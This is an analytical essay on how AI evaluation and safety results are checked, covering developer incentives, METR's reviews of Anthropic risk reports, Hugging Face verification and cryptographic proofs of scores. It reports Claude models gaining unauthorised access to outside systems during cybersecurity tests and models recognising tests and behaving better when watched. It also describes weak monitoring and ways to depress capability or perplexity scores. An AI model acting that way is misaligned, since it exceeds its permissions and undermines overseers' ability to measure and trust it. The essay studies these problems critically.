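Even a company with ample resources can publish an incomplete account. On 30 July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of test runs, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the gap in August while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit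 that evaluates leading AI models, and then found a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious. No hobbyist could have searched on this scale, and Anthropic published the correction itself, but it found the error in its first count while preparing to show its records to an outsider.

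In the Evaluation Cards data, Reuel and colleagues found that only 0.8% of safety benchmark results came from the developer alone, compared with 15.1% for agentic benchmarks. The low share doesn't show that outsiders had checked developers' safety claims. If developers seldom publish scores on public safety benchmarks, nearly all the results will come from outsiders and there will be few claims to check. A company's internal test of whether its model could help someone make a weapon would probably not appear in such a collection.

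Those internal tests are also harder to repeat. Anyone can download an open model, but a closed model runs on computers its owner controls. In the tests that led to the four incidents, Claude ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of the released models, which is standard for such tests. A customer who repeated one on the released version might measure how often the model refuses rather than what it can do. Outsiders can't test an unreleased model unless the company gives them access.

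Companies also have reasons to keep some of the evidence private. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of its safety information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. It has therefore begun to give a team from METR access similar to an employee's.

### When the developer prefers a low score

A developer may have to add safeguards or delay a release if its model scores high on a test of dangerous abilities, such as hacking, so a low score is more convenient. The developer can get a low score without falsifying anything, just by making little effort to bring out what the model can do.

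Suppose a company has promised extra safeguards for any model that can complete at least half of 50 hacking tasks. Its new model always completes 10 of them and never completes another 20. On each of the remaining 20, it has a 30% chance of success per attempt. If the attempts are independent and a task counts as completed once any attempt succeeds, the expected score after k attempts per task is

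(10 + 20 × (1 − 0.7^k))/50

| Attempts per task | Expected score | Reaches the 50% threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | No |
| 3 | 46% | No |
| 5 | 53% | Yes |
| 10 | 59% | Yes |

A company that allows the model one attempt per task can truthfully report 32% and release it without the extra safeguards. But a hacker can often tell whether an attack has worked and try again, so five or ten attempts may be closer to real use. If the same tasks formed a public leaderboard, the company would have a strong incentive to allow ten attempts and publish 59%. Better tools or a better prompt could raise the score further, so a low score shows only what the testers were able to get the model to do.

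Technical faults are also harder to notice in safety evaluations. In the cybersecurity audit by Berriche and colleagues, GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% on SecEval because the hosting service rejected every request, and 81.4% after the researchers changed one setting. SecEval is a multiple-choice test, so 0.3% was clearly far worse than guessing. A model can't pass a hacking task by guessing, so a score near zero on one wouldn't look suspicious. A developer hoping for a low score might also be less likely to investigate it than one hoping for a high score.

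Selection can also lower scores, since the worst of ten equally good versions scores, on average, as far below their true level as the best scores above it. On a test of dangerous capabilities, however, contamination would make a model look more dangerous than it is, so a company has a good reason to remove it.

The reversal applies only to tests of dangerous abilities. As on a leaderboard, developers want high scores on tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, and on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game these benchmarks. This is similar to the problem of contamination on hubs, and rerunning the benchmark wouldn't solve it.

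Companies sometimes disclose information that reflects badly on them. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, from "very low" to "low". The report containing the new estimate also disclosed that contractors had used models without bioweapon filters for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Most press coverage led with the new risk rating, although The Next Web considered the missing filters more serious. An admission in a long safety document may get little attention if nobody has the job of reading all of it.

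### What evaluation reports leave out

*Audit Cards* includes the most direct comparison with the documentation gaps on hubs. It reviews 20 evaluation reports on leading models, published between 2023 and 2025 by developers and outside testers. It scores each report on nine items, giving 0 points for no coverage, 1 for minimal coverage and 2 for full coverage. The scores measure only disclosure, so a report on a badly run test could still earn full marks.

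The reports averaged 0.86 points per item. They scored highest for stating limitations (1.30) and for explaining what the testers evaluated (1.25) and how (1.15). They scored much lower on the testers' access and resources (0.35) and on the integrity of the process (0.15), which covers how the organisation chose the testers, who paid them and any conflicts of interest. Only 7 of the 20 gave any information about access or resources, such as computing power and time. Four stated whether they had gone through peer review or another quality check before publication. None stated when its findings would become obsolete, for example after further training of the model.

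The five reports on closed models by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have an average score of 1.00, compared with 0.68 for the eight reports by developers of downloadable models. This fits the idea that the companies with the most advanced closed models document their tests better, but the comparison is rough because it covers only 13 reports, and an average of 1.00 still means minimal disclosure.

Outside testers' reports were only slightly more complete than developers' own. The seven by Apollo Research, METR and the government institutes averaged just under 1.0, against about 0.8 for all 13 developers' reports. None of the seven scored any points for integrity. Readers usually trust outside testers because they are independent, but these reports did not give readers the information to judge that.

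Most governance frameworks did not ask for the missing information. Of the 21 in the review, which included laws and companies' own policies, eight asked for disclosure about the integrity of the process and two about the testers' access. The EU's rules asked for both, though the review used a draft of the Code of Practice. The researchers also interviewed ten experts, who pointed out that developers give outsiders access to closed models voluntarily and that policymakers lack the time and technical knowledge to read the reports closely.

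Twenty reports are a small sample, and the researchers chose them rather than sampling at random. Their review shows that incomplete reporting isn't confined to hobbyists, but it can't establish whether the reported results were wrong.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Outsiders with access to non-public information provide better evidence on that. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

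Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers its models as of 15 July, including one it had not released. The section on misalignment relies on several claims rather than a single score. Anthropic argues that the models are unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent most of the harm if such misalignment did occur. The report also includes Claude's review of this reasoning.

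Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had read the internal version of the report but no other company data, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions. METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments, and none affected the conclusions.

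METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, so its agreement would not necessarily extend to a more capable model with the same protections. The judgment that abilities were limited also depends on tests, and a test that fails to bring out a model's full abilities makes the model look safer. Users can partly check the results for the released models, but they can't test the unreleased one.

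Jurkovic and colleagues were much more critical of the evidence for the conclusion. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. A regulator can learn very little from a "low" result if the method would probably return the same result when the risk was high.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. After seeing them, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for withholding them, since examples of what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. But people who read only the public report would still have got too favourable a view of the monitoring. Selective reporting on a hub can have the same effect.

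METR's agreement is also weaker confirmation than rerunning a benchmark, which produces new data. Jurkovic and colleagues were judging an argument that Anthropic had written from evidence Anthropic had collected. If a test had failed unnoticed, they would probably have missed it too. Cotra adds that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control.

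METR had extensive access to non-public data for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the same report's section on AI that automates AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed an early-warning threshold by July. These judgements are consistent because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger is high. The threshold is part of Anthropic's own safety policy, and the company had changed the one for this kind of risk since its previous report. A developer in that position sets the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether its model has reached it.

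Greater access did not let the public check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on the same day, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up its competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so another expert might have disagreed.

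The earlier reviews were similarly mixed. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and then reviewed the company's planned changes.

Overall, METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk more readily than it accepted the evidence for it. This supports part of the argument from hubs, because the faults METR found resemble missing information and selective reporting, and METR did not accuse Anthropic of inventing or inflating results. However, all these reviews concern one company, which chose to let a reviewer in, and companies that refuse may have weaker evidence. Anthropic isn't the only company willing to give a reviewer access, since Google, Meta and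 OpenAI have also given METR internal models and non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

### Models that recognise tests

Safety tests have a further problem that matters much less for a mathematics score. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. If it misbehaves in a share r of real tasks, recognises a share a of test tasks and always behaves well when it does, then

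misbehaviour rate in the test = r × (1 − a)

If r is 2% and a is 80%, the test would show a rate of 0.4%, or about 4 cases in 1,000 tasks instead of 20. An outsider who reran the same test would find the same low rate and appear to confirm it.

There is evidence for this worry. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that its new model GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was that such awareness may have weakened the company's alignment assessment. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that awareness of tests may be more common than the company believes.

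Results can be difficult to interpret even when something goes wrong, as the cybersecurity incidents show. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. If Claude believed what it was told, its actions show how it behaves in an exercise, but they are far more worrying if it realised that the systems were real.

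Anthropic initially told Congress in a letter that the mistake in the setup explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that the company later walked back the letter and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded it could have handled the matter better. Lawmakers had received a developer's favourable interpretation of its own tests before the company had finished examining them.

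### A safety limit based on perplexity

A recent proposal would make a developer's own figures the basis of a safety limit. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with the limits changing over time. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that their suggested yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, the measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

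perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)/n)

Perplexity has some advantages for this purpose because it is a single number, needs no answer key or human judge, and changes smoothly as models improve. But lower perplexity means better prediction, so a company that wanted to stay within the limit would prefer a higher perplexity, just as it would prefer a worse score on a test of dangerous abilities.

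Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has a stake in how any limit works, but simple arithmetic supports his objection that perplexity is easy to game.

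The choice of unit alone can determine whether a model crosses a safety threshold. If companies needed extra safeguards for any model with a perplexity below 7, Llama-2-7B would need them when the evaluator averaged over tokens (5.47) but not over words (8.79). An agreement that specified the unit would also have to specify the text, or a company could avoid the safeguards by choosing text that its model predicts badly.

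A company could also alter the model's predictions, for example by averaging them with a uniform distribution over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. A token with probability p would then get 0.5p + 0.000005. The ranking of the tokens doesn't change, so a program that always picks the most probable token writes the same text. But nearly all the tokens in the test text get about half their original probability, so the perplexity roughly doubles. An inspector with full access to the model could detect and undo this, but someone who received only the reported figure could not.

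Keeping the test text private would protect it from contamination but make the reported result harder to check. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI published its record of how well its models predict text, measured on its own code. Other companies can't repeat that measurement without the same code, and they would be reluctant to give OpenAI their models to test.

Kaplan also warned that the limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well. Such training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text. A company could then report its perplexity honestly, stay within the limit and still build a more dangerous model.

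## Checks by hubs and independent evaluators

An inspector with full access to a model could undo a company's tampering with the model's perplexity figure, but most readers lack that access and depend on someone else to check the score. Hugging Face has tried running the tests itself and now certifies where a test ran. Independent evaluators run their own tests, and some publish their logs or keep their questions secret.

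### Tests that Hugging Face ran

Hugging Face's early attempt to check results used an automatic evaluator that tested models on the Hub. A bot then opened a pull request in the model's repository, such as *Add verifyToken field to verify evaluation results*, to attach a token showing that Hugging Face's evaluator had produced the scores. The results would "remain listed as verified on the Hub leaderboard" only if the model's owner accepted the request.

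The Open LLM Leaderboard tested models on a much larger scale. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* traces the leaderboard to an internal team that wanted to compare several published models. The team found the models' scores nearly impossible to reproduce, as developers had released them without the code used to produce them. Some figures looked doubtful, but in most cases the developers had chosen prompts or settings that favored their models. Hugging Face therefore ran every model with the same version of the LM Evaluation Harness, on the same hardware, with the same questions in the same order.

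Fixed settings couldn't prevent contamination, and by mid-2024 Hugging Face saw signs of it in some newer models, particularly on GSM8K and TruthfulQA.

When a host tests every model the same way, any mistake in its method applies to all of them. The leaderboard's first version cut off answers to GSM8K at a colon, which lowered the scores of models that wrote at length. Some models, mostly from 01.AI, scored zero on GSM8K and later did well on harder mathematics. In February 2025, Hugging Face found that it had been rejecting correct answers on another test, MATH-Hard, because of their formatting. *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* reports that Hugging Face re-evaluated 3,751 submissions. The average on that test rose by 4.66 points, and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking. Hugging Face could correct all these scores together because it had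 run the tests, whereas developers who run their own tests each have to find and fix such an error separately.

The host also decides how to combine the scores. In 2024, Hugging Face began to rescale each one so that guessing earned 0 and a perfect result 100:

rescaled score = 100 × (score − guessing score)/(100 − guessing score)

In Hugging Face's example, model A gets 0 on an open-ended test and 52 on a test with two options per question, while model B gets 10 and 40. Their plain averages are 26 and 25, so A leads. When the scores are rescaled so that random guessing counts as 0, A's 52 becomes 4, and B's 40 becomes 0 because it is worse than guessing. B then leads with an average of 5 to A's 2, although neither model's answers have changed.

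### Why the Open LLM Leaderboard closed

The leaderboard ran on Hugging Face's research computers when they had spare capacity. In its first year it tested more than 7,500 models, many of which had few users. Some people submitted many variants at once, so in 2024 Hugging Face let users vote on which models to test first. The leaderboard eventually tested 11,000 models, less than 1% of the number that Laufer and colleagues later counted on the Hub.

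A Hugging Face maintainer wrote in a forum reply that discussions about contamination were on hold while the team finished its own evaluation harness, and that the staff were "stretched quite thin".

In March 2025, the Hugging Face employee burtenshaw announced that the leaderboard had been retired and listed several alternatives. burtenshaw argued that sharing the load was more sustainable than relying on one company to evaluate every language model. The post contained no mention of a shortage of staff or computing time, but both probably made the leaderboard harder to keep up. One user replied that the alternatives covered only the big providers' models and left independent developers with nowhere to compare their own. Outside testers with small budgets will naturally start with the most widely used models, so the closure was a greater loss for obscure ones.

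### What the proof token shows

Community Evals, launched in February 2026, left testing once again to whoever wants to publish a score. To earn the "verified" badge, a developer runs the benchmark with Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation harness, on HF Jobs, a service that rents out computing time. The run produces a proof token, which the developer adds to the score's file.

Hugging Face describes the token as "cryptographic proof of auditable evaluation". It should stop a developer from getting a badge for an invented or mistyped number. The early evaluator's token was stronger evidence because Hugging Face ran the test itself. Now the developer starts the job on computers that Hugging Face supplies.

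The token behind a verified badge can't alone prove that a result is reproducible, although Hugging Face's launch announcement said that these badges "prove that the results can be reproduced". A second run might give a different score by chance, and a developer could run the test ten times and submit the token from the best run. Inspect can also send questions to a model hosted elsewhere, so readers would need the job's records to confirm that the weights on the Hub produced the answers.

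The token also doesn't show that the score is a fair measure of the model. A score would still get the badge if the model had been trained on the test data, or if the test was badly configured, like the one in the audit by Berriche and colleagues that cut off Qwen3.6's answers at the first line break.

So far the badge has had almost no effect, because hardly anyone uses it. Eight months after the launch, VIDRAFT's audit found it on none of 1,108 leaderboard entries, and Blanco notes that the 44 first-place entries lacked it.

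Developers probably have little reason to get their scores verified. An unverified score can rank first, and running the test on rented computers costs money that a developer with its own machines doesn't need to spend.

The rules may also prevent some developers from earning the badge. Hugging Face's documentation as of December 2026 allows exactly one evaluation framework per benchmark, and its sample configuration for AIME 2026 specifies MathArena. The badge requires Inspect, so a developer who follows that benchmark's instructions apparently can't earn it. This doesn't explain why nobody had a verified score on Humanity's Last Exam, which is set up for Inspect.

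Hubs can also run complex tests. In *Evaluating agents on the Hub* (November 2026), Rogge described running six open models on Physical-Engineering's Last Exam, a private Google benchmark, entirely on Hugging Face's infrastructure. Each task in a modern agent test can involve a whole software project and hundreds of actions by the model. Such tests usually require a powerful workstation and a laptop that stays on for a day. If developers can rent the computing they need by the job, they have one less reason to avoid the badge, though someone still has to pay for it.

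### Two meanings of "verified"

The Evaluation Cards website also marks some results as verified, but for a different reason. According to EvalEval's *Get a verified checkmark*, an organisation earns the mark by submitting its data through its own Hugging Face account. The mark means that the numbers "come straight from the source".

The checkmark protects against impersonation and copying errors. If a volunteer copies a score from a PDF and drops a digit, the result won't carry the checkmark. But when the source is the model's developer, the checkmark confirms only that the developer reported the score, so a score that the developer invented and submitted from its own account would also qualify.

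The Hub's badge and the EvalEval Coalition's checkmark are easy to confuse because the two systems exchange data. The coalition's guide for contributors explains both how to earn the checkmark and how to send results to the Hub. It also describes the Hub's badge as a sign that a score is "independently verified", although developers can run the verified job themselves.

| Mark | What earns it | What remains unknown |
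|---|---|---|
| "Verified" by Hugging Face's early evaluator | Hugging Face's program produced the score | Whether the model had trained on the questions |
| "Verified" on the Hub since 2026 | The test ran on HF Jobs with Inspect | Whether the model had trained on the questions, whether the settings were fair, and how many other runs there were |
| "Verified" on Evaluation Cards | The organisation's own account sent the data | Whether anyone ran the test |
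| "Community" on the Hub | Someone proposed the score in a pull request that is still open | Whether the score is right |
| "Source" on the Hub | The entry links to logs or another page | Who ran the test, unless the linked page makes it clear |

A source link shows where a number appears, but the leaderboard data has no field for who ran the test, so readers can mistake a link for outside confirmation. Of VIDRAFT's 11 first places, seven linked to the company's own model cards and four to the benchmarks' own pages.

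### Posting a rival score

Anyone can propose a different score through a pull request, and the EvalEval Coalition's converter can do this in bulk for MMLU-Pro, GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and GSM8K. It compares each result from Every Eval Ever with the scores already in the model's repository and in open pull requests, and flags a conflict if the scores for the same task differ. A person has to review the list and type a confirmation before the tool posts anything.

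This takes little work when the results already exist, and it could reveal many disagreements. However, the model's owner can still close the request or hide the result. A closed request normally stays in the repository's list of past discussions, where readers can find it, but most will look only at the displayed scores.

An owner may have a good reason to close a request, for instance if the score comes from someone who wants to harm a competitor. But the rules don't require the owner to give that reason or to let a neutral person decide.

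A benchmark's maintainers have a similar power over their leaderboard. If they hide a model, it disappears from all of that benchmark's tasks, the models below it move up, and the model's page no longer shows the results publicly. They can therefore remove a score they believe is false, even if the developer stands by it. Someone who posted a rival score can't override the maintainers or the developer.

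Every Eval Ever, by contrast, keeps both results when two disagree, as in the LLaMA dispute over MMLU. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* explains that each record gets a unique identifier and that nobody can delete it or quietly overwrite it. Readers can therefore see the whole disagreement, but a wrong score also stays beside the right one.

### Outside testers

Outside testers can choose their own settings and publish results that the developer dislikes, but what they can test depends on access. They can download an open model and keep a copy. For a closed model, they usually have to use the same online service as customers. Latent Space's *Benchmarks 201* warns that companies change the models behind these services over time, so a later tester may get a different score. Testing a model before its release requires the developer's cooperation.

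Epoch AI, a nonprofit that relies on grants and commissioned work, publishes its results on a public website. According to its *Why benchmarking is hard*, the group both runs tests and collates results, so readers need to check which scores come from its own runs. Its budget limits how many times it can repeat a test.

Artificial Analysis, which helped expose Reflection 70B's false scores, and Vals AI are both companies. Vals AI says in *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* that it runs all its own evaluations and creates many of its benchmarks in-house. But both companies need customers, and AI developers are among the people most interested in benchmark results. Readers therefore have reason to ask whether a tester earns money from the companies it ranks, even if there is no sign of favouritism.

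HELM, Stanford's academic project, releases records that let others check its work. IBM Research reports that the reruns by Batzner and colleagues mostly matched the official results, despite faults such as the empty answers from Pythia, and that the team traced the differences to specific procedural defects. HELM's errors became public because someone could compare its records with a new run, a comparison that isn't possible for most developers' scores.

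Government institutes are publicly funded and don't need to sell anything to developers. The UK AI Security Institute has evaluated leading models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members of the institute's international network, including Kenya, Japan and the European Union.

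The British institute still depends on companies' cooperation. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes three years of testing and research in partnership with industry and says that the institute is not trying to impose requirements on developers. Some of the institute's published results are also anonymous. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, for example, reports how many hacking tasks various models solved without identifying the models or their developers. The newest models solved 55% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts. Readers can see how quickly such abilities are growing, but they can't compare the figure with any company's own claim.

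Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluators testing for dangerous abilities often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, which can make their tests less rigorous. They propose a common way to describe the kinds and levels of access. If reports used it, readers could see how long an evaluator who found nothing alarming had to test the model, and whether they had its weights or only a customer's account.

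Giving evaluators more access doesn't guarantee a useful result. For example, when METR reviewed Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Some leading companies have promised to let evaluators examine their operations, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make sure that this access produces something useful.

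Testing modern agents is also expensive. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) says that some evaluations of the most advanced models now require hundreds of millions of tokens. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, testing one model on one benchmark would cost $3,000 if the test used 300 million tokens. Running it eight times to reduce noise would cost $24,000.

The institute found that tests with a fixed budget can systematically underestimate agents, especially newer ones. An outside evaluator who gives an agent a smaller budget than its developer did may therefore get a lower score even if the developer's score was accurate. The institute has released a tool called optstop that keeps testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough. This avoids some unnecessary runs, but hard tasks that take an agent a long time will still be expensive to test.

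### Published logs

A cheaper check is to read the records from an earlier test. A good log contains the settings and every question, answer and mark. UK AISI explains that Inspect keeps detailed logs, and Every Eval Ever can store each answer alongside the overall score. Reading the records takes only time, while IBM Research estimates that repeating the tests in the database would cost up to $370,000.

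A reader who has the model's answers can see whether they stop mid-sentence or whether the grading program rejected correct ones, and can regrade them under another rule without running the model again. Singapore's institute found its error on GSM8K in much this way, with help from its American and British counterparts.

Logs also reduce the computation needed to test a suspicious score. Suppose a developer claims 90% on a 500-question test and publishes its log, but the model's true accuracy is 70%. An outsider could rerun 50 random questions with the same settings, using about a tenth of the computation of a full run. The model would answer about 35 correctly on average, with less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching the 45 implied by the claim. This check works only for large exaggerations. If the true accuracy were 85%, the model would answer at least 45 of the 50 correctly about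 22% of the time.

Without such a rerun, readers have to trust that the log is genuine. A developer could edit the logged answers before publishing them, and Every Eval Ever's validation tool checks the submitted record but doesn't repeat the test. A log of one run also doesn't show what happened in runs the developer didn't publish. Contamination is usually invisible in a log too, because a remembered answer can look the same as one the model worked out.

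UK AISI's *Transect* (2026) notes that agents try many strategies, run into errors and hand work to other agents, and that reconstructing what happened from a long log can take considerable time and expertise. Language models can help, but they can also misread a log. Transect, a free tool from the institute, turns a log into an interactive report where reviewers can check interpretations against the original text.

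*How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Ghosh, September 2026) describes a joint effort by the two organizations. Their existing tools fit together well because Every Eval Ever has a converter for Inspect logs. Wider use of the converter would prevent many of the blank fields that Reuel and colleagues counted, but only for evaluators who choose to submit their logs.

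### Hidden test questions

Logs that include every test question can become training data for the next model. To avoid this, some testers keep their questions private. *Challenging Human-Level Models* gives the examples of Vals AI, which wrote its own tests for finance and law, and Scale AI, which ranks models on private tests of languages, mathematics and coding. GPQA's creators let people download the questions only after requesting access. This keeps the questions away from ordinary web crawlers, but a person who gets access can still copy them.

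If the questions stay secret, a developer can't train on them or tune its prompts to get the best score. Testers can also use hidden questions to estimate how much exposure has inflated scores on a public benchmark. For example, they could split a new set of 500 questions at random, publish half and keep the rest secret. The random split makes the halves about equally difficult, which avoids the main problem with writing a matching test later, as Scale AI did with GSM1k. For a model that gets 80% right, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so a 15-point lead on the published half would be hard to attribute to chance.

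Test questions are hardest to keep secret with closed models, because the tester has to send them to the developer's computers, where the developer could record them and work out the answers. Under the EU's rules, the AI Office can tell a company to turn off this logging, but a private tester has to rely on the company's promises.

When a test is secret, readers have to trust whoever keeps the questions. Several research groups were able to find mistakes in MMLU's answers and publish improved versions because the test was public, but outsiders could not do this with a secret test. Ghosh notes more generally in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (2026) that private methods, code and data are harder for others to scrutinise. A keeper could also show the questions to a favoured developer, and readers could not tell from the ranking.

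OpenAI paid Epoch AI to produce most of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and received many of the problems and solutions under a verbal agreement not to train on them. The public learned of OpenAI's role only in December 2024, around the time the company announced a record score for o3. Epoch AI said it would withhold some solutions from OpenAI so that it could test the company's models on problems they couldn't have trained on. There is no evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders had no way to check.

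## Cryptographic and hardware proof of a score

Readers of a closed model's score on a secret test have to trust both the developer who holds the weights and the tester who holds the questions. Cryptography can replace much of that trust while keeping the weights and questions secret. The developer can attach a mathematical proof that its model produced the reported answers, or run the test inside a sealed part of a processor that signs the result. Either would be stronger evidence than Hugging Face's proof token, which ties a score to a job on the company's own service.

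### Hashes and commitments

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short, fixed-length string called a hash, often 256 bits long. Anyone who hashes the same file gets the same string, but changing a single weight produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash if the function is secure. A developer that publishes the hash H(W) of its weights W therefore can't later pass off other weights as the same model.

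A commitment is a published value that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. The simplest kind hashes the data together with a secret random number r:

C = H(data, r)

The developer publishes C now and reveals the data and r later, when anyone can redo the calculation. The random number r protects data that is easy to guess. Without it, an outsider could work out that the developer had committed to "ten versions" by hashing every number up to a hundred.

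A hash is enough to identify the tested weights of an open model, and anyone can then rerun the test. The developer of a closed model can publish a cryptographic commitment that fixes the weights, but this doesn't prove how well they perform.

### Proving the model's calculation

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a reader that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the committed weights produce a given answer to a given question.

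Checking such a proof can take far less work than repeating the calculation. Language models consist largely of matrix multiplications, and multiplying two n-by-n matrices A and B in the usual way takes about n³ steps. To check a claimed product C, a reader can pick a random vector v and test whether

A(Bv) = Cv

This takes only about n² steps. If C is wrong and the arithmetic is modulo a prime p, the test passes with probability at most 1/p. Real proof systems combine many checks like this and use commitments so that the reader doesn't need the matrices. The random numbers come from a hash of what the developer has already committed to, so the developer can't choose convenient ones. Solberg (2026) calculates in *Sable* that a false proof has about a 1 in 2^103 chance of passing in one such system, under standard assumptions.

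South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied the idea to whole evaluations. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that needs no exchange of messages with the reader. Their software converts a model into a fixed list of arithmetic steps and generates one key for making proofs and another for checking them. The developer runs the benchmark as usual, then produces a proof π for each question x and answer y, and publishes

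(x, y, π, H(W))

A reader verifies each proof, checks that they all carry the same weights hash, and grades the answers. If a user later doubts which model gave some other answer, the developer can prove that answer came from weights with the same hash.

Publishing every answer lets competitors train on them. South and colleagues therefore describe a further proof that also covers the marking and reveals only the final score. Proving the marking is simple for multiple-choice questions but much harder for programming tests, where the developer would also have to prove what happened when the model's code ran.

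Proof systems replace the model that developers normally run with a version that uses only whole numbers, so the proof applies to that version. They do this because ordinary models use rounded decimals, and their results can change with the order of the additions. Solberg found that whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU and 1.7 on GSM8K, but many leaderboard leads are smaller than those margins.

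### How much the proofs cost

South and colleagues could prove the outputs of only tiny models. They needed about 46 minutes (2,781 seconds) to prove one output of a language model with 250,000 parameters, and the key for making the proof took up 219 gigabytes. At that speed, proving single-letter answers to the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond one after another would take more than six days. *NanoZK* (2026) reports that EZKL, the toolkit South and colleagues used, ran out of memory on a 64-gigabyte machine once the model's internal width exceeded 512, a small fraction of a modern language model's width.

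Systems designed for language models are much faster. According to Solberg, zkLLM, also from 2024, proved models with up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes per run. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured its time to prove a run of Llama-2-7B at 388.3 seconds. In November 2026, Anthropic and outside collaborators released FlashProve, which they tested on Meta's 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, it handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100 graphics processor. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the one previous proof for this model took 14.3 hours to cover 1,000 tokens.

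| System | Model and parameters | One proof covers | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT, 250,000 | One output token | 2,781 s | 2.69 s |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B, 7 billion | One run of the model | 388.3 s | 2.36 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | A text of 1,024 tokens | About 9 s | 17 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion | A text of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 19 s |

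The hardware differed, and the FlashProve time is an average over proofs made in batches. With FlashProve, proving still takes 72 to 94 times as much computing as running the model, and with Sable it takes 41 to 50 times as much.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) comes closer to a benchmark result, because it proves that committed weights give a claimed value on public evaluation texts. Proving time for 512 tokens ranged from 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters to 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. Committing to the weights took another 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, or about half an hour for the largest model.

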